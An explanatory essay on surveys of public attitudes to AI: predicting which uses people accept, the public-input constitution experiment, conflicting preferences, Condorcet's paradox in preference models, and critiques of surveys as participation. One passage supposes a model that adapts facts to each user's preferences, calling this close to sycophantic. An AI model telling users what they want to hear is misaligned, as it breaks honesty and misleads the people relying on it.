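Suppose 60% of people consider a use of AI risky, 50% beneficial, 10% dishonest, 30% unnatural and 40% a threat to accountability. The predicted rating is then 4.05, almost exactly neutral. If the share who consider it dishonest rises to 50%, the prediction falls to 3.14.

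The team tested the method on all 100 applications by fitting a model to 99 of them, predicting the remaining one, and repeating this for each application. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability. Predictions based on risk and benefit alone accounted for 69.6%, so people seem to object to some uses for reasons other than their likely consequences.

The 91.4% applies to averages. Differences between applications accounted for only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings, so two people could easily disagree about the same application. The same participants supplied the qualities and the ratings, and someone who dislikes an application may tick every criticism on the list.

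Eriksson and colleagues checked for this halo effect by calculating each quality's score separately among people who accepted an application and people who rejected it, then averaging the two, so that an application's risk score did not depend on how many people disliked it. These averaged scores predicted 46.6% of the variation in acceptability. The researchers regard this as strong support for their theory, but it is about half the original figure. The true value may lie in between, because the check probably relied on very few people for applications that nearly everyone accepted or rejected.

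Supporters and opponents largely agreed on which applications were riskier (a correlation of 0.69) but barely agreed on which were more beneficial (0.20). The benefit item is also a poor measure of beneficence because it asks only whether "someone" benefits. For example, 45% of participants saw a benefit in a company feeding an AI system false data to bias its results, presumably a benefit to the company. They still rated this 1.50 for acceptability, and 95% called it dishonest.

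The study did not include fairness among the five qualities, so it can't show how much fairness matters to acceptance. It does show that a pollster can predict fairly well which uses of AI the public will reject, but public rejection doesn't establish that a use would do harm. People with experience of an application tended to find it more acceptable, perhaps because using it had reassured them or because people who object to an application avoid it.

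### Public input into a model's principles

Some surveys ask how an AI system should behave rather than how it does behave. Respondents are better able to answer this question, because they can say what they want from a system without knowing anything about it.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for a language model. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI system should behave and could add their own. The organisers made a list from statements with broad support. Anthropic trains its models partly by Constitutional AI, in which a model checks replies against a written list of principles and developers use the results in training. The company trained one model on the participants' list and another on the list its staff had written.

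About half the ideas on the two lists overlapped, but the public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions and did about as well in language and mathematics. Researchers rarely train a model on survey answers and then measure its behaviour, as they did here. Because the lists differed in several ways, the test does not show which of the public's principles reduced the bias.

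The exercise had little direct effect on how companies consult the rest of the world. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) found no other step towards a more participatory form of Constitutional AI, and criticised this one for including only US citizens. Researchers have since proposed ways to train models on conflicting preferences, but developers have not yet applied these methods to widely available models.

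People can also agree on a principle but mean different things by it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe a project in which people in Nigeria, Germany and Japan all wanted AI in education to be accessible. The Nigerians meant that its output should be good, while the Germans and Japanese meant that it should adapt to the student.

### What an average hides

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 people wrote when researchers asked them to instruct an AI model how to behave. They sorted the answers by the values people mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, mentioned by 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Only 12% mentioned equality or social justice, a category that included requests to be fair. The others may still have cared about fairness, because people wrote just a few sentences and may have left out whatever they took for granted.

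People who asked for truth wanted different things. Some wanted the model to present every side and let them decide. Others wanted expert consensus, and a few wanted unpopular views that they thought political correctness suppressed. An answer about vaccines that satisfied the second group could look like propaganda to the third.

Other requests contradicted each other. Of the 229 people who mentioned whether a model should seem human, 57% were in favour, 33% were against and the rest had mixed views. Of those who mentioned restrictions on harmful content, 65% were in favour and 23% were against.

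Developers usually train a single preference model on many people's choices between two replies. If 63% of raters prefer the warmer reply, the AI system may become warm with everyone. The other 37% would then get the kind of reply they rejected, even though the average rating had gone up. Comparisons of two replies also leave out conditions, such as the "unless otherwise asked" in one participant's request that the model never sound human.

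Combining people's preferences can even produce a result that would make no sense as one person's opinion. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three kinds of answer as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | expert consensus | all sides | unpopular views |
| B | all sides | unpopular views | expert consensus |
| C | unpopular views | expert consensus | all sides |

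Two thirds of people prefer answers that give the expert consensus to answers that present all sides, two thirds prefer answers that present all sides to answers that give unpopular views, and two thirds prefer answers that give unpopular views to answers that give the expert consensus. This cycle is known as Condorcet's paradox. A preference model that gives each kind of answer a single score can't reproduce all three majorities, so it must contradict at least one of them.

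Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that companies consider letting models adapt to different users' values. This would work well for warmth, which mainly affects the user. It is riskier for truth, since a model that gives each user their preferred version of the facts is close to sycophantic. Adapting to each user also can't settle disputes about harmful content, because the content may harm someone else.

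People's stated preferences may also differ from their choices. The researchers checked 50 of the participants' conversations with language models and found factual claims in 12, of which nine contained at least one error. In two cases, the participant had chosen the reply with the most mistakes. These numbers are small, but they show how people who want accuracy can still choose inaccurate replies when they don't know the facts.

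### The case for asking people anyway

*Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) argues that surveys can give a false impression that the public has taken part in decisions about AI. It reviewed 44 papers that reported public surveys. Fourteen claimed a representative sample, but the papers used the term inconsistently. Thirty-eight did not report testing their questions beforehand, and 11 had no author from the country they studied.

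The team found similar faults in its own pilot survey of 282 people in six countries. The questions were in English, even in Chile, and some participants replied in other languages. The researchers sought advice on the wording for Japan and learned that "story" could suggest either a factual account or gossip. With about 50 people per country, the survey did not represent any continent, although the team could truthfully have advertised it as a study "across six continents".

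Their deeper objection is that surveys give participants little power. Participants seldom choose the questions, see the results or influence what happens next. In Sherry Arnstein's well-known 1969 ladder of citizen participation, opinion surveys belong to consultation, the fourth of eight rungs. A company can pay for a survey, publicise the favourable answers and ignore the rest.

Part of this criticism applies less to the polls Roser compared, which all publish their full questions and results. Gallup's interviews in four countries are the kind of testing that Tahaei and colleagues found missing. But even when a poll's methods are good, respondents have no control over how governments and companies use their answers.

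Tahaei and colleagues accept consultation as a legitimate but insufficient step, and they do not want researchers to abandon surveys. When people aren't asked, a company's staff often decide for them. As in the bail example, people who live with an algorithm's decisions have a claim to be consulted even if they can't explain how the algorithm works, just as patients may object to a hospital's rules without medical training.

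Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that choosing principles for AI is a political problem and calls for a fair process. Such a process would need some protection for minorities, since a majority could vote for a system that treats them badly. It would also need to give participants more influence than a poll does. Tahaei and colleagues suggest involving affected communities in choosing the topics and framing the questions. A company could go further by stating before the survey which decisions the answers might change, and telling participants afterwards how it used their answers.
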